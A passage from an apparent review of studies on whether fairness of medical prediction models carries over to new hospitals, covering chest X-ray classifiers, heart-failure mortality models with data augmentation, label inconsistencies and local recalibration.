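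Tests again found several changes at once, in age and sex, five prior illnesses, and treatments. They found no direct change in the label, laboratory results or vital signs, but they may have lacked the power to detect one because they had to adjust for thousands of variables. The reason for admission, which was missing from the model's data, strongly affects nearly all these variables. Singh and colleagues' method of keeping only stable features would have left no features to predict with.

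### Chest X-rays from six sources

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, three from the US, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. The networks detected three conditions or the absence of any finding. The researchers grouped patients by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. They measured fairness as the gap between groups in the more dangerous error, which was missing a disease or declaring a sick patient healthy.

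The sites differed in both images and disease rates. A collapsed lung appeared in 3.4% of the Boston images, 28.4% of one US collection and 0.3% of the Spanish one.

Fairness methods worked well in Boston. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and some fairness methods closed this gap while keeping overall performance similar. But closing gaps in error rates tended to widen the gap in calibration, so the reliability of a given predicted risk differed more between groups.

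To see whether fairness transferred, Yang and colleagues correlated each model's gap in Boston with its gap elsewhere. A correlation of 1 would mean that the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with groups defined by age. For a collapsed lung, with groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had weak positive ones. Overall performance transferred much more reliably.

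Simple arithmetic explains how a fair model can become unfair:

target gap = source gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One model trained on Stanford images misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost equal rates. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of about 3 points.

Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a model before seeing any new site, across 42 combinations of site, task and attribute. They considered only models that performed nearly as well as the best ordinary one. Choosing the model whose internal representation revealed least about the patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the source. They measured this by training a second classifier to predict the group from the representation. Among training methods, using an adversary to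 hide the group gave the smallest gaps at new sites on average.

This is useful evidence for a designer with no target data, but it is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ suggests. Even a perfect separation between two sets of 42 results could not produce a value that small, so Yang and colleagues probably compared the 1,000 averages they obtained by resampling. The 42 combinations also share sites and patients. Yang and colleagues set decision thresholds separately for each data set to maximise the F1 score, which requires labels.

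### Heart-failure deaths in Boston and at Stanford

Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, asked whether giving small racial groups more influence in training helps at another hospital or in a later period. They weighted these groups' patients more heavily, duplicated their records, or generated synthetic patients. They trained models to predict which heart-failure patients would die in hospital, using either 43,663 stays in Boston or 23,566 at Stanford from 2016 to 2019, and tested both sets of models on 37,008 Stanford stays from 2021 to 2024.

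None of these methods consistently improved the AUC within racial groups, and some made it worse. One method of generating patients raised some groups' true positive rates by 4 to 13 points when the model flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, but the improvement disappeared with thresholds chosen for accuracy. Weighting and duplication helped one type of model trained at Stanford, by up to 15 points for some groups.

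The smallest groups provided very little data. The earlier Stanford data contained 79 stays by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, of which about two (3%) ended in death. Synthetic patients modelled on so few deaths add no information about how other patients in the group die. Results may differ for images. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) reports benefits from synthetic training examples.

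Kumar and Rose also tested a published equation that is still used to estimate these patients' risk. Its accuracy was between 93% and 96%, but it identified none of the deaths in any racial group. It therefore satisfied equal opportunity, because its true positive rate was zero in every group. The models trained on earlier Stanford data without augmentation did little better, identifying fewer than 5% of deaths.

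### Whether labels mean the same thing in both places

All these measurements treat the target's labels as correct. For the skin model, several clinicians judged each US case, while some of the Australian and New Zealand labels came from biopsies. Suppose a model always agrees with clinicians, and clinicians agree with biopsies 85% of the time. If biopsies provide the labels for half of older patients and a tenth of younger ones, and clinicians label the rest, the model's measured accuracy is 92.5% for older patients and 98.5% for younger ones. The 6-point gap comes entirely from how the cases were labelled, but a designer relying on these local labels could change the model to correct it.

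Other labels partly reflect what an institution does. Whether a patient stays more than three days depends on discharge practice as well as illness, so a change in how this label relates to the features could come from the patients or from the unit. Everyone in the census sample is asked about their income, so the census avoids the selective labels of a lender's records or the stop-and-frisk data.

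### Adapting systems already in use

None of these studies adapted a deployed system for group fairness with local labels and then measured the result. They also provide little real evidence about credit and none about hiring. Both John and Coston et al. used loan data that only imitate real records.

Researchers do adapt medical models locally for other reasons. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reviews models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. Some studies recalibrated or refitted these models with local patients so that predicted chances matched actual birth rates. An estimate that is too low can discourage treatment or block funding. But a clinic-wide correction can still leave errors that differ between groups. For example, if two groups of equal size have true birth rates of 35% and 25%, a model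 that predicts 30% for everyone is correct on average but too low for the first group and too high for the second.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of prenatal ultrasound, of which 27 tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy there was lower by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 studies compared results between groups, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. None reported validating a remedy for unfairness on future patients.

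Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical AI models on outside data. Schrouff and colleagues suggest first running a model at the new site without letting it influence care. The site could then compare the model's predictions with local outcomes, retrain it if necessary, and keep monitoring fairness once clinicians start using it.
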